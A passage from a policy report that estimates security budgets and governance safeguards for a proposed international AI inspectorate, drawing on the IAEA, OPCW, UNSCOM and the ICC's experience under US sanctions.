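Two estimates for the US government's AI testing centre go into more detail. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the US science policy group FAS, proposes an expanded centre that would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. It would have an isolated computing core built to SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Between 25 and 35 per cent of the staff would work in "security operations", but that category includes testing AI models for misuse, so the figure does not show how many would defend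 the centre itself.

The computing core might need only 128 to 512 chips. At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, these would cost $4–16 million. Newer chips cost more, but most of the set-up money would probably still go on other things.

IFP, a US think tank, estimates that the same centre needs $26 million a year for a limited role or $84 million for all its assigned tasks. IFP starts with the staff each task requires, adds 10 per cent for overheads, and then adds 10 per cent of the new total for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing. The estimate has no separate line for security, but its method of counting staff first suits an inspectorate much better than taking a percentage of the ICT budget.

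### Why a percentage rule fails

Suppose an inspectorate spends $100 million a year, 10 per cent of it on ICT. If it follows the industry benchmark from the 2018 UN meeting and spends 7 per cent of its ICT budget on security, its security budget is $700,000. At an assumed $230,000 per employee, including benefits and office costs, that pays for three people.

Staffing one monitoring desk around the clock takes about 5.3 employees, if each works 1,650 of the year's 8,760 hours, and costs $1.2 million. The inspectorate's three employees could cover the desk for just over half the year, with nobody left to update software, vet staff or investigate alerts. Under the same rule, an inspectorate would need a total budget of about $174 million to staff that one desk, which would use up all its security money.

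Setting the security budget as a percentage of ICT spending works better for a large organization, where extra money for ICT usually means more computers to protect and more people to share the work. A small inspectorate needs a minimum team even if its ICT budget is small. It may also face the same attackers as a large one, because a state deciding whether to spend $10 million on an operation cares about the secrets it could obtain, whatever the victim's budget.

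### Building the budget from the bottom

The following budget is for an inspectorate that spends $200 million a year. It has 200 people with access to secret inspection data, including 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has. It tests AI models at the companies' own data centres, so it does not need to store copies.

The low case is a minimum for an organization that expects OC4 operations, which a state-sponsored group can mount. The high case adds protection against OC5 operations, a leading state's top-priority operations.

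The low case assumes that each security employee costs $230,000. This looks reasonable for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000, and IFP multiplies salaries by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, which brings the top of that range to $234,000. The high case uses IFP's figure for US technical staff, about $350,000.

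| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1 person on duty at all times | 2 people on duty at all times |
| CISO and engineers | 8 people | 20 people |
| Incident response | 3 people | 8 people |
| Vetting and counter-intelligence | 3 people, and $5,000 per background check | 10 people, and $20,000 per background check |
| Attack testing | 1 test a year | 4 tests a year |
| Isolated systems | $5 million network | $25 million network |
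| Protected rooms | 500 square metres at $10,000 each, with 1 guard | 1,500 square metres at $20,000 each, with 2 guards |
| Secure field equipment | $15,000 per inspector, replaced every 3 years | $40,000 per inspector, replaced every 2 years |
| Supplier checks | 2 people and $250,000 of laboratory tests a year | 6 people and $2 million of laboratory tests a year |
| Breach reserve | One $5 million breach every 10 years | One $20 million breach every 4 years |

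Most of these quantities and prices are assumptions, including every price for vetting, building work, attack testing and recovery from a breach. A real planner should replace them with quotations from suppliers. The budget also assumes the following:

- Each attack test takes four person-years of work at $350,000 each. The high case follows Nevo's proposal for quarterly tests of important US systems.
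- Maintaining and replacing the isolated network costs 20 per cent of its purchase price each year, and room upkeep costs 5 per cent of the building cost.
- A guard costs $100,000 a year in the low case and $150,000 in the high case, and each post needs 5.3 guards.
- Employees stay for seven years, the OPCW's limit, and have a background check when they join and another midway. The inspectorate therefore checks about 57 people a year.

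These assumptions produce the following costs, in millions of dollars.

| Item | Start-up, low | Start-up, high | Yearly, low | Yearly, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| CISO and engineers | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Incident response | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Vetting and counter-intelligence | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Attack testing | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Isolated systems | 5.0 | 25.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
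| Protected rooms | 5.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Secure field equipment | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Supplier checks | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Breach reserve | 5.0 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Total | 18.0 | 86.0 | 9.6 | 42.9 |

The budget covers about 21 security employees in the low case and about 55 in the high case, not counting guards. They should start work before the inspectorate receives any secret information. Hiring them a year early would add about $5 million to the start-up cost in the low case and $19 million in the high case.

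The monitoring line covers only the isolated network, and the ordinary ICT budget would pay for monitoring everything else. In the low case, the person on duty works alone and would have to wake a colleague before taking any action that needs two people.

The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment also creates a security problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that it already drives away expertise. If an AI inspectorate had the same limit and 200 people who knew its secrets, about 29 of them would leave each year, some perhaps for the companies they used to inspect. The counter-intelligence team would have to keep in touch with former employees as well as current ones.

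Inspectors may have to replace field equipment long before it breaks. AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so measuring tools may soon become outdated. Inspectors may also have to discard a laptop if border officials take it out of their sight.

The breach reserve starts with enough money for one breach, because an attack could come in the first year. The inspectorate keeps this money until a breach occurs, so the reserve is less of a burden than the table suggests. The assumption of one serious breach every four years does not seem too pessimistic, given that the ICC discovered two intrusions in less than two years.

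### The share of the total budget

Some of these costs grow with the organization, so the next table assumes that background checks, isolated systems, room upkeep and field equipment rise in proportion to the total budget, while everything else stays the same. It uses the same percentage rule as the earlier example.

| Total yearly budget | Percentage rule | Low case | High case |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
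| $50 million | $0.35 million (0.7%) | $8.1 million (16%) | $35.7 million (71%) |
| $200 million | $1.4 million (0.7%) | $9.6 million (4.8%) | $42.9 million (21%) |
| $500 million | $3.5 million (0.7%) | $12.7 million (2.5%) | $57.4 million (11%) |

On a budget of $50 million a year, the high case is impossible because it would leave less than a third of the money for inspections. Even the low case would take a sixth of the budget. At $500 million, the low case looks easily affordable, but an inspectorate of that size might have regional offices with their own protected rooms and networks, which the calculation leaves out.

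About $20 million a year, or 10 per cent, would be a reasonable first request for a $200 million inspectorate. In the low case, a single resignation could leave the monitoring desk empty on some nights. The high case would be hard to justify to member states before the inspectorate had tested cheaper defences.

The number of security employees affects the cost more than any other assumption. Starting from the low case at $200 million, increasing the team from 21 to 55 people adds $7.7 million a year. The larger breach reserve adds $4.5 million, quarterly attack tests add $4.2 million, and the larger isolated network adds $4 million. Raising the cost of each employee to $350,000 adds $2.6 million for a team of 21 and $6.6 million for a team of 55.

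Pay could matter more if the inspectorate needs security specialists who also understand how companies build advanced AI. Senior engineers in that field may earn between $500,000 and $3 million a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. With IFP's multiplier, five people at the bottom of that range would cost $4.5 million, almost half of the low case.

The low case is well above what comparable bodies visibly spend on security. Ignoring the difference between euros and dollars, it equals about 2.7 per cent of the IAEA's budget, compared with 0.5 per cent for the IAEA's separate safeguards security line. It equals about 10 per cent of the OPCW's budget, compared with a one-off payment of 2.1 per cent into the OPCW's security fund. Both bodies pay for some security under other headings, so the real gap is smaller. A new inspectorate would also have to pay for buildings and networks,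 which both bodies already have.

FAS's set-up cost is much higher than even the high case here, partly because it covers a whole testing centre. An inspectorate that kept copies of advanced AI models would need something similar to FAS's isolated computing core. Keeping those copies could cost more than all the other start-up items together.

### Holding less information

An inspectorate could reduce these costs by collecting less data. If only 50 of its 200 people needed access to secret data, and its isolated network and protected rooms shrank to a quarter of their size, start-up costs would fall by about half. They would drop from $18 million to just under $10 million in the low case and from $86 million to about $42 million in the high case. Yearly costs would fall by only 12 or 13 per cent, because the inspectorate would still need engineers, attack tests and monitoring staff.

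Holding less information also limits the damage from a breach and may make states and companies more willing to cooperate. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters. That would mean fewer sites and files, but a state could move forbidden work to smaller clusters.

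#### Checks on site

Scher and colleagues would apply something like the IAEA's rule on sensitive designs to a company's code and data. Inspectors could read them at the company's data centre but not take away data or storage devices. This saves money on storage and protected rooms.

The company controls the computers inspectors use to read the code, and could show them a harmless version. Inspectors could bring their own equipment, but the company might reasonably fear that it would record more than agreed. Inspectors would also find it harder to compare data from several sites.

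Some physical checks need little sensitive data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips and checking their identifiers as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre within two. These checks could show that the chips are still there, but not what they are being used for.

On-site work also moves much of the cost from security to inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years to check what left the gate. At $230,000 per inspector, a team that size would now cost $6.9 million a year for a single site, nearly three quarters of the inspectorate's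 security budget in the low case.

#### Results without raw data

The inspectorate could instead receive only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to do this. Sensors would measure the chips' power use, or network taps would copy the data passing between chips. A small computing cluster trusted by both sides would then repeat part of the declared work and check that it matched. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* also suggests a data centre that the parties verify together.

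With this method, a thief who broke into the inspectorate might find only a list of sites that had passed or failed. The inspectorate could manage with fewer vetted analysts and less protected storage, but somebody would have to pay for the trusted cluster. The cluster would also need strong protection, since it would briefly handle secrets from many companies.

Bare results are also hard to check later. If inspectors discover a fault in the test after a year, they cannot rerun it if they didn't keep the data. They could store only checksums and require companies to keep the originals, but a company might claim to have lost its files. Changing one result from "fail" to "pass" might also be easier than forging a whole set of measurements. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to find reliable ways to detect code and data designed to fool a partial repeat of the work.

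#### Verification built into hardware

AI chips could record their own activity and prove cryptographically that they had followed the rules. This could eventually reduce the data the inspectorate holds and the number of visits it makes. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that physically controls access to a model could also let states verify commitments about who uses it.

The inspectorate should not count on these savings in its first budget. Baker and colleagues expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress, and some existing chips may need replacing. Scher and colleagues think secure mechanisms on the chips would take another two to five years to develop, but that adapting existing chips might take one or two years if somebody is already tracking them.

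Hardware checks would also create a new target. If every chip used the same design, one flaw could let violators cheat at every site. Someone who stole the secret keys used to approve results could approve false ones. Scher and colleagues would consider giving the council the power to switch off chips remotely. An intruder who gained that power could shut down data centres across a country. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. An inspectorate that adopted remote shutdown would probably need the high case for the systems that controlled it, even if it held little other data.

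#### Early deletion

Deleting old files is cheap and requires no new technology. An inspectorate that creates 100 site files a year would eventually hold 1,000 if it kept each one for ten years, but only 200 if it deleted them after two. A thief who copied everything at once would then get 80 per cent fewer files.

Early deletion helps less against a patient intruder. Someone who read every new file for two years would obtain 1,200 files in total under the ten-year rule and 400 under the two-year rule, a reduction of two thirds. Early deletion also saves little money, because storing a file costs far less than employing the people who protect it.

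The main disadvantage is that some violations only become visible over many years. A state might move a few chips out of its declared sites each year, and inspectors might need old registers to notice. A violator could also delay an investigation until the evidence was due for deletion. The inspectorate could reduce both problems by keeping the register and any disputed files for longer. It could still delete copied company documents as soon as it had settled its findings.

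#### Anonymous informants

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows informants to report anonymously. Because the inspectorate would not have the names of those who did, someone who stole every file still could not identify them unless details in their reports gave them away.

Letting informants stay anonymous makes it easier for a rival state to send false reports, and may prevent inspectors from asking follow-up questions. The treaty also promises informants asylum and safe travel, which nobody can arrange without knowing who they are. An inspectorate could let informants stay anonymous until they ask for help, then keep their names on paper in a safe that takes two people to open.

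## Keeping an inspectorate's security independent of the states it inspects

Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first oversee and fund the inspectorate. It would also inspect them, and both have intelligence services that could mount a top-priority operation against it. A state in this position can also vote against a security budget, recommend a supplier or lend an engineer. These options are easier than hacking and look like normal participation by a member state.

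### Money

A member state could pay its dues late to weaken an inspectorate's defences, and its motive would be hard to prove. If members also approve the security budget every year, a state that dislikes a project can oppose it each time until the others give up.

Members could instead approve the security budget for five years at a time, fund it through assessed contributions and reserve it for security. This would take little money from inspections. Suppose one member owes a quarter of a $200 million budget and pays nothing. If the inspectorate cuts everything by 25 per cent, a $20 million security budget loses $5 million. If security keeps its full $20 million, all other work gets $130 million instead of $180 million, a cut of 28 per cent.

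A protected budget doesn't guarantee that the money will arrive, so the inspectorate would also need a reserve. A single payment of $20 million would cover one year of security. Finance ministries dislike leaving money idle, and members may try to reclaim the reserve when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), created in 1999 to check that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, was funded from a small share of Iraq's oil export revenue, according to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*. Because it did not rely on dues, no member state could cut off its funding by withholding them. But the UN could fund it this way only because it already controlled the oil money, and no leading AI state would accept similar terms.

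An AI inspectorate might charge a fee on each chip in its register. A fee of $10 a year on two million chips would cover the $20 million and would be trivial compared with the $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025. However, the states where the chips are located would probably have to collect the fee, and they could stop doing so.

Earmarked donations carry a different risk, because a state could offer security equipment made by its own industry or a grant that covers only a data centre on its territory. To avoid this, an inspectorate could accept only cash, pool it and let its own staff choose what to buy. It would probably receive less, since many donors want a visible project in return.

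### The host state

The conventions on privileges and immunities protect a UN organization's archives "wherever located and by whomsoever held". The host state may not search or seize them and must also protect them from others. The UN's lawyers confirmed to Flores Callejas and colleagues that this protection covers electronic data, and some recent agreements with host states explicitly count emails and computer records as archives.

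According to CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, Austria, which hosts the IAEA and the CTBTO, has stated that a host state that learns of malicious cyber activity against an international organization must take all appropriate steps to protect the organization. An AI inspectorate outside the UN system would not inherit any of these rights, so its founders would have to write them into its charter and its agreement with the host state.

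The law helps much more against open demands, such as a search warrant, than against secret interception, because an organization cannot protest about a wiretap it has not found. The host state also controls the power supply, the cables outside the building and staff visas. Its intelligence service knows the city better than anyone the inspectorate could hire.

The most detailed precedent is an agreement between Luxembourg and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in force since September 2023. The ICRC holds medical records of war victims and confidential exchanges with armed groups and states. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability in the digital era*, explain how the agreement applies the old rules to computers:

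- Luxembourg may not interfere with the ICRC's data or equipment "by cyber means" or intercept its communications.
- Its officials may not enter the ICRC's part of a data centre without permission, except in a fire or similar emergency.
- If Luxembourg provides the data centre, it has to protect it as well as it protects its own.
- Luxembourg has to share what it knows about cyber operations that could harm the ICRC's systems.
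- People who work for the ICRC's suppliers have a limited immunity, so nobody can force them to disclose what they learned on the job.

Under laws such as the US CLOUD Act, two governments can agree that each may demand data directly from the other's cloud companies. Some of these laws let a government forbid the company to tell its customer, so a company might legally hand over an inspectorate's files without the inspectorate knowing. In the agreement, Luxembourg also promised that any such arrangement with another government would state that it excludes ICRC data.

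Raab-Gray and Marelli both work for the ICRC, which may explain their favorable view of the agreement with Luxembourg, but they acknowledge its gaps. It contains no explicit duty to stop an attack in progress, and it leaves the procedure for sharing information to a later agreement. They also repeat Marelli's earlier warning that an organization can rely so heavily on its host's cyber expertise that it compromises its own independence. The agreement binds only Luxembourg, so it places no obligations on states that are more likely to attack.

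Legal protection of this kind costs little money, though the host may want something in return. An inspectorate would still need technical protection against the host. It could encrypt its data before it leaves the building and keep a second copy in a state on poor terms with the host. In the low case of the worked budget, duplicating the isolated network and protected rooms would add $10 million to the start-up cost and $1.8 million a year. A second site also gives intruders another place to break in, so the copy should be unreadable without a key held elsewhere.

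### Suppliers

Legal immunity also protects data that a supplier holds. CKN's *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data* (2023), a briefing from a Dutch research network on China, notes that Chinese cloud providers may handle data that Europeans have given to the UN, and that neither European nor Chinese law applies directly to it. But immunity does not oblige a company to keep serving a customer, as the ICC has found.

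In February 2025 the US president signed an order allowing sanctions against people involved in the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and citizens of US allies. The Court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, was sanctioned first. He later reported losing his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft denied cutting him off, according to TechSpot. Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026) reports that sanctioned judges lost credit cards and access to several US services, and that the Court paid salaries months in advance in case it lost its bank accounts. Microsoft was also a key technology partner of the prosecutor's office. Opinio Juris' *Artificial Sanctions* (2025) raises the question of what would happen to the platform through which outsiders submit evidence if sanctions reached the company.

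The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package, on about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform*. The German state wholly owns the supplier, ZenDiS, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). The Court has therefore moved from a supplier that one government can pressure to one that another government owns. This is probably an improvement, since Germany is a member of the Court. The code is also open, so the Court could in principle keep running it without ZenDiS.

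Buying from Europe did not solve the whole problem. According to CNews' Russian report *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026), ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the Court for fear of US sanctions. Such fears are reasonable because, as Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains, a foreign company that ignores US sanctions may lose access to the US banking system.

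On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. Americans may now supply the Court with goods or services only under a licence or an exemption, and the broadest licence expires on 7 April 2027, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. A separate licence covers email, web hosting and video conferencing. Peter Harrell, a legal scholar quoted by Cybernews, thinks the United States issued it to avoid strengthening Europe's case for leaving American technology. The Court may therefore keep its email because of US commercial interests unrelated to its work.

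The published cost of the Court's preparations is low. Its draft budget for 2027 sets aside more than €1 million to keep its computer systems running, partly by moving to services outside US jurisdiction, and €140,000 for advice on the move. Member states also let it draw on a €10 million contingency fund. CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026) reports these figures, citing the Russian state news agency TASS. The two budget items total roughly €1.14 million, about 0.6 per cent of what the Court requested for 2025. That total probably leaves out much of the staff time, and the work had begun before 2027.

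Changing suppliers in a hurry also creates security risks. Staff have to learn to configure unfamiliar software safely, and a small supplier may fix flaws more slowly than Microsoft. An AI inspectorate could avoid some of these risks by choosing software it can run without the supplier and by practising a switch every year. Chips would be harder to replace. With a stock of spare machines, the inspectorate could keep working through a ban for a year or two, but it would have to buy them while relations were still good.

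*US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the scholar Benjamin Thorne as saying that the US administration may see the Court as an "institutional pilot" for pressure on other bodies. This is one scholar's reading, but if he is right, an AI inspectorate would be more vulnerable than the Court, because it would depend on American technology for its inspections as well as its office systems.

### Staff on loan

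Governments often lend experts to international bodies and keep paying their salaries. This arrangement is tempting for an inspectorate because most people who understand advanced weapons or AI work for the states and companies it inspects. However, it also places an employee of the lending government inside the inspectorate.

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), UNMOVIC's predecessor in Iraq, relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. In 1996 US technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, citing a Washington Post report, recounts that they also hid antennas in the equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders. The eavesdropping had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate, and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about it.

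The Post's reporter, Barton Gellman, wrote that the CIA did tell their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters staff would not get in the way. Duelfer told Sutterlin (2000), in *Interview with Charles Duelfer*, that he was on loan from the US State Department. Gellman's account relies on unnamed officials, and the White House and State Department would not comment on it directly. But the US government had confirmed an earlier eavesdropping operation in Iraq.

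One official told Gellman that Washington wanted a second channel because "we did not want to rely on a multinational body". The United States was one of UNSCOM's main supporters at the time, so even a state that wants an inspectorate to succeed can exploit the inspectorate's access.

The remedy was for the inspectorate to employ its staff directly. In *UN Resolution 1284*, the Security Council asked for UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Under the plan the United Nations (2000) described, UNMOVIC would pay its own staff, give temporary inspectors UN contracts and accept experts provided free of charge only with the chairman's express approval. Governments could supply intelligence to UNMOVIC but could not expect any in return.

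About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, partly because of the change of contracts and partly because of the long halt in inspections. The Arms Control Association reported worries that their successors would be worse at spotting discrepancies in Iraq's declarations. An AI inspectorate that replaced 20 loaned experts with its own employees, at $230,000 each, would spend an additional $4.6 million a year.

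An inspectorate's staff need vetting, because a UN contract does not make someone loyal to the UN. If the inspectorate leaves this to each candidate's home government, that government can clear its own agents and block people it dislikes. But an inspectorate that does all the vetting itself has no access to police and intelligence files. It could ask the home government for relevant facts but make the decision alone, and keep new employees away from files about their own country. That restriction would prevent a new analyst from a leading AI state from working on files about the country they know best, which is a real loss for a small team.

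### A board that includes likely intruders

The states on the governing body have to decide whether the defences are worth the money, but a full list of weaknesses would help any state that wanted to break in. If managers decide how much to tell these states, they may prefer to leave out their own failures.

The more people who see a list of weaknesses, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader had a 2 per cent chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three readers and about 51 per cent with 35, one from each state on the IAEA's board.

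A better arrangement is a small panel of independent experts who can read everything on the inspectorate's premises but take nothing away. They would tell the full board how capable an attacker the latest security test simulated, how long the testers went unnoticed, how many serious flaws stayed open for more than 90 days and whether recovery exercises worked. Delegates could then judge whether security was improving, while an intruder would learn very little about where to start. The panel should choose the measures, since managers would be tempted to pick flattering ones.

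UNMOVIC had a similar body, the College of Commissioners, which met at least every three months to advise the chairman on policy and on his reports to the Security Council. UNMOVIC's plan allowed the chairman to restrict details of inspection sites and timing to those who needed them. The College is a model only for the structure, because its purpose was not to check security.

Five experts working 30 days a year at an assumed $2,000 a day would cost $300,000. Finding them may be harder than paying for them. People with enough experience of state intrusions have usually worked for a state, and the board would have to trust their word without being able to check it.

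### Should national cyber agencies help?

All these safeguards limit states' involvement, but states have most of the people who know how to stop the most capable attackers, which is why RAND expected SL5 to require their help. An agency that reads an attacker's messages may also learn of an operation before it begins. In 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian officers outside the OPCW's building, which the OPCW's own staff could hardly have done.

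Opponents can reply that defending a network takes much the same knowledge as attacking it. To defend an inspectorate's network, an agency has to learn which software it runs, who administers it and where its monitoring is weak. After UNSCOM, an inspected state would also have good reason to ask what else the helpers had installed. Even honest help could damage trust. Raab-Gray and Marelli warn that if a host state retaliates for an attack on an organization, the state it retaliates against may stop seeing the organization as neutral.

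Much of the disagreement is about how much access a state needs in order to help secure the inspectorate's systems. Suppose four states each have an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking into those systems in a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 34 per cent. One of the four then provides help that cuts the chance for each of the other three to 5 per cent. If the helper's own chance stays at 10 per cent, the overall risk falls to about 23 per cent. If what it learns while helping raises its chance to 30 per cent, the overall risk rises to 40 per cent. The help reduces the overall risk only if the helper's own chance stays below about 23 per cent.

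The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every breach as equally harmful. An inspectorate might mind a breach less if the intruder were a state keeping the agreement, but it cannot know in advance which states those are. Taking a helper's advice on a design is much safer than letting the helper run the monitoring, because giving advice leaves the helper with no access to the system.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Threats it leaves open |
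|---|---|---|
| No outside help | No state learns the weaknesses by invitation | Top-tier intruders with methods the staff have never seen |
| Help from one state | The best skills and early warnings | Spying or tampering by the helper, and rivals who reject the findings |
| Joint teams from rival states | Each side watches the other | Both sides learn the weaknesses, and each hides its best methods from the other |
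| Private testers | The inspectorate can choose and replace them | The most advanced state methods, and pressure on the testers from their home government |
| Shared UN provider | Round-the-clock monitoring at a lower price | Intruders who enter through other clients or recruit the provider's staff |

Joint teams from two rival states look most useful for checking equipment before it holds any secrets. If each state's team independently finds 60 per cent of hidden flaws, together they miss only 16 per cent. If one of the states planted a flaw, its team will not report it, and the other team has a 40 per cent chance of missing it. That is still far better than relying only on the state that planted it. Joint teams are less suitable once the system is running, because every test would give both states' intelligence services a list of its weaknesses. They also protect smaller members poorly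 if the two rivals agree to leave a flaw in place.

Private testers carry less political risk, but many have worked for an intelligence service, and their government may be able to compel them to disclose what they learn. A shared provider such as UNICC is a sensible choice for payroll and email, but its many consultants make it a poor choice for inspection records.

An inspectorate would probably do best to combine these arrangements. It could accept warnings from any state without giving information back, invite rival states to review designs and new equipment together, and hire private testers for the working system. Its own staff would run everything. If a top-tier intruder got in and the staff could not remove them, the head could invite a national agency for a fixed number of days, with an employee beside each visitor and a complete record of what the visitors did. Afterwards the inspectorate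 should rebuild every system the visitors touched. That is expensive, but a breach this serious would require much of the same work anyway.

### Provisions for the charter

Managers can quickly change an internal policy, so the founders should put the most important protections in the charter. Six provisions would cover most of the dangers above.

**Appointment.** The head would choose the security chief from a list drawn up by the independent panel, for a single seven-year term. The chief and the head would come from different countries, and neither could have worked for an intelligence service in the previous ten years. Two thirds of the board would have to agree to dismiss the chief. The main objection is that a state could use its allies' votes to keep an incompetent or disloyal chief in office, so the head should be able to suspend the chief and cut off their access immediately, while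 the board decides. The ban on recent intelligence staff would also exclude some of the best candidates, but they could still work for the chief.

**Direct access.** The chief could brief the head at any time and the board at least twice a year, and nobody could edit the chief's reports. A head might object that this creates a rival who can appeal to member states whenever the two disagree. The arrangement is partly meant to allow such appeals. Limiting board briefings to security and holding them with the head present would reduce friction. The chief could still speak to the panel alone.

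If a system was unsafe, the chief could disconnect it for up to 72 hours. The head could overrule the chief only in writing, with a copy to the panel. But a state could exploit this rule by staging a minor intrusion just before an inspection, hoping the chief would shut down the network. Inspectors would therefore need to be able to complete a visit with paper plans and offline equipment. The inspectorate would have to pay for that training even if no state ever tried this.

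**Protected budget.** Members would approve security spending for five years, and the inspectorate would pay for security before other work if dues ran short. A reserve would cover one more year. A finance ministry could fairly object that nobody knows what security will cost in five years, particularly as AI changes what attackers can do, and that a guaranteed budget invites waste. The security chief could move money between staff, equipment and tests as needs changed, and auditors could still examine the spending. Members could raise the total halfway through but not lower it.

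Outside testers chosen by the panel would try to break into the inspectorate's network at least once a year, and the same company could not run two tests in a row. Each test increases the number of people who know how to get in, and changing companies increases it further. To limit this risk, the inspectorate could restrict each team to one part of the network, keep the team's notes on its own premises and repair serious flaws before the next team arrived. Without the tests, the inspectorate would not know about flaws that a capable intruder may already have found.

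**Disclosure.** The inspectorate would tell affected states, companies and individuals within seven days of concluding that someone had probably taken or altered their information, even if it did not yet know the full extent. This would prevent a repeat of 2019, when the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna did not disclose a breach. A prompt warning may also alert the intruder or reveal to a violator that the evidence against it has been damaged, so the panel could approve a delay of up to 30 days. It could not delay warnings to informants in danger, and the inspectorate should warn them before it notifies the government they reported on.
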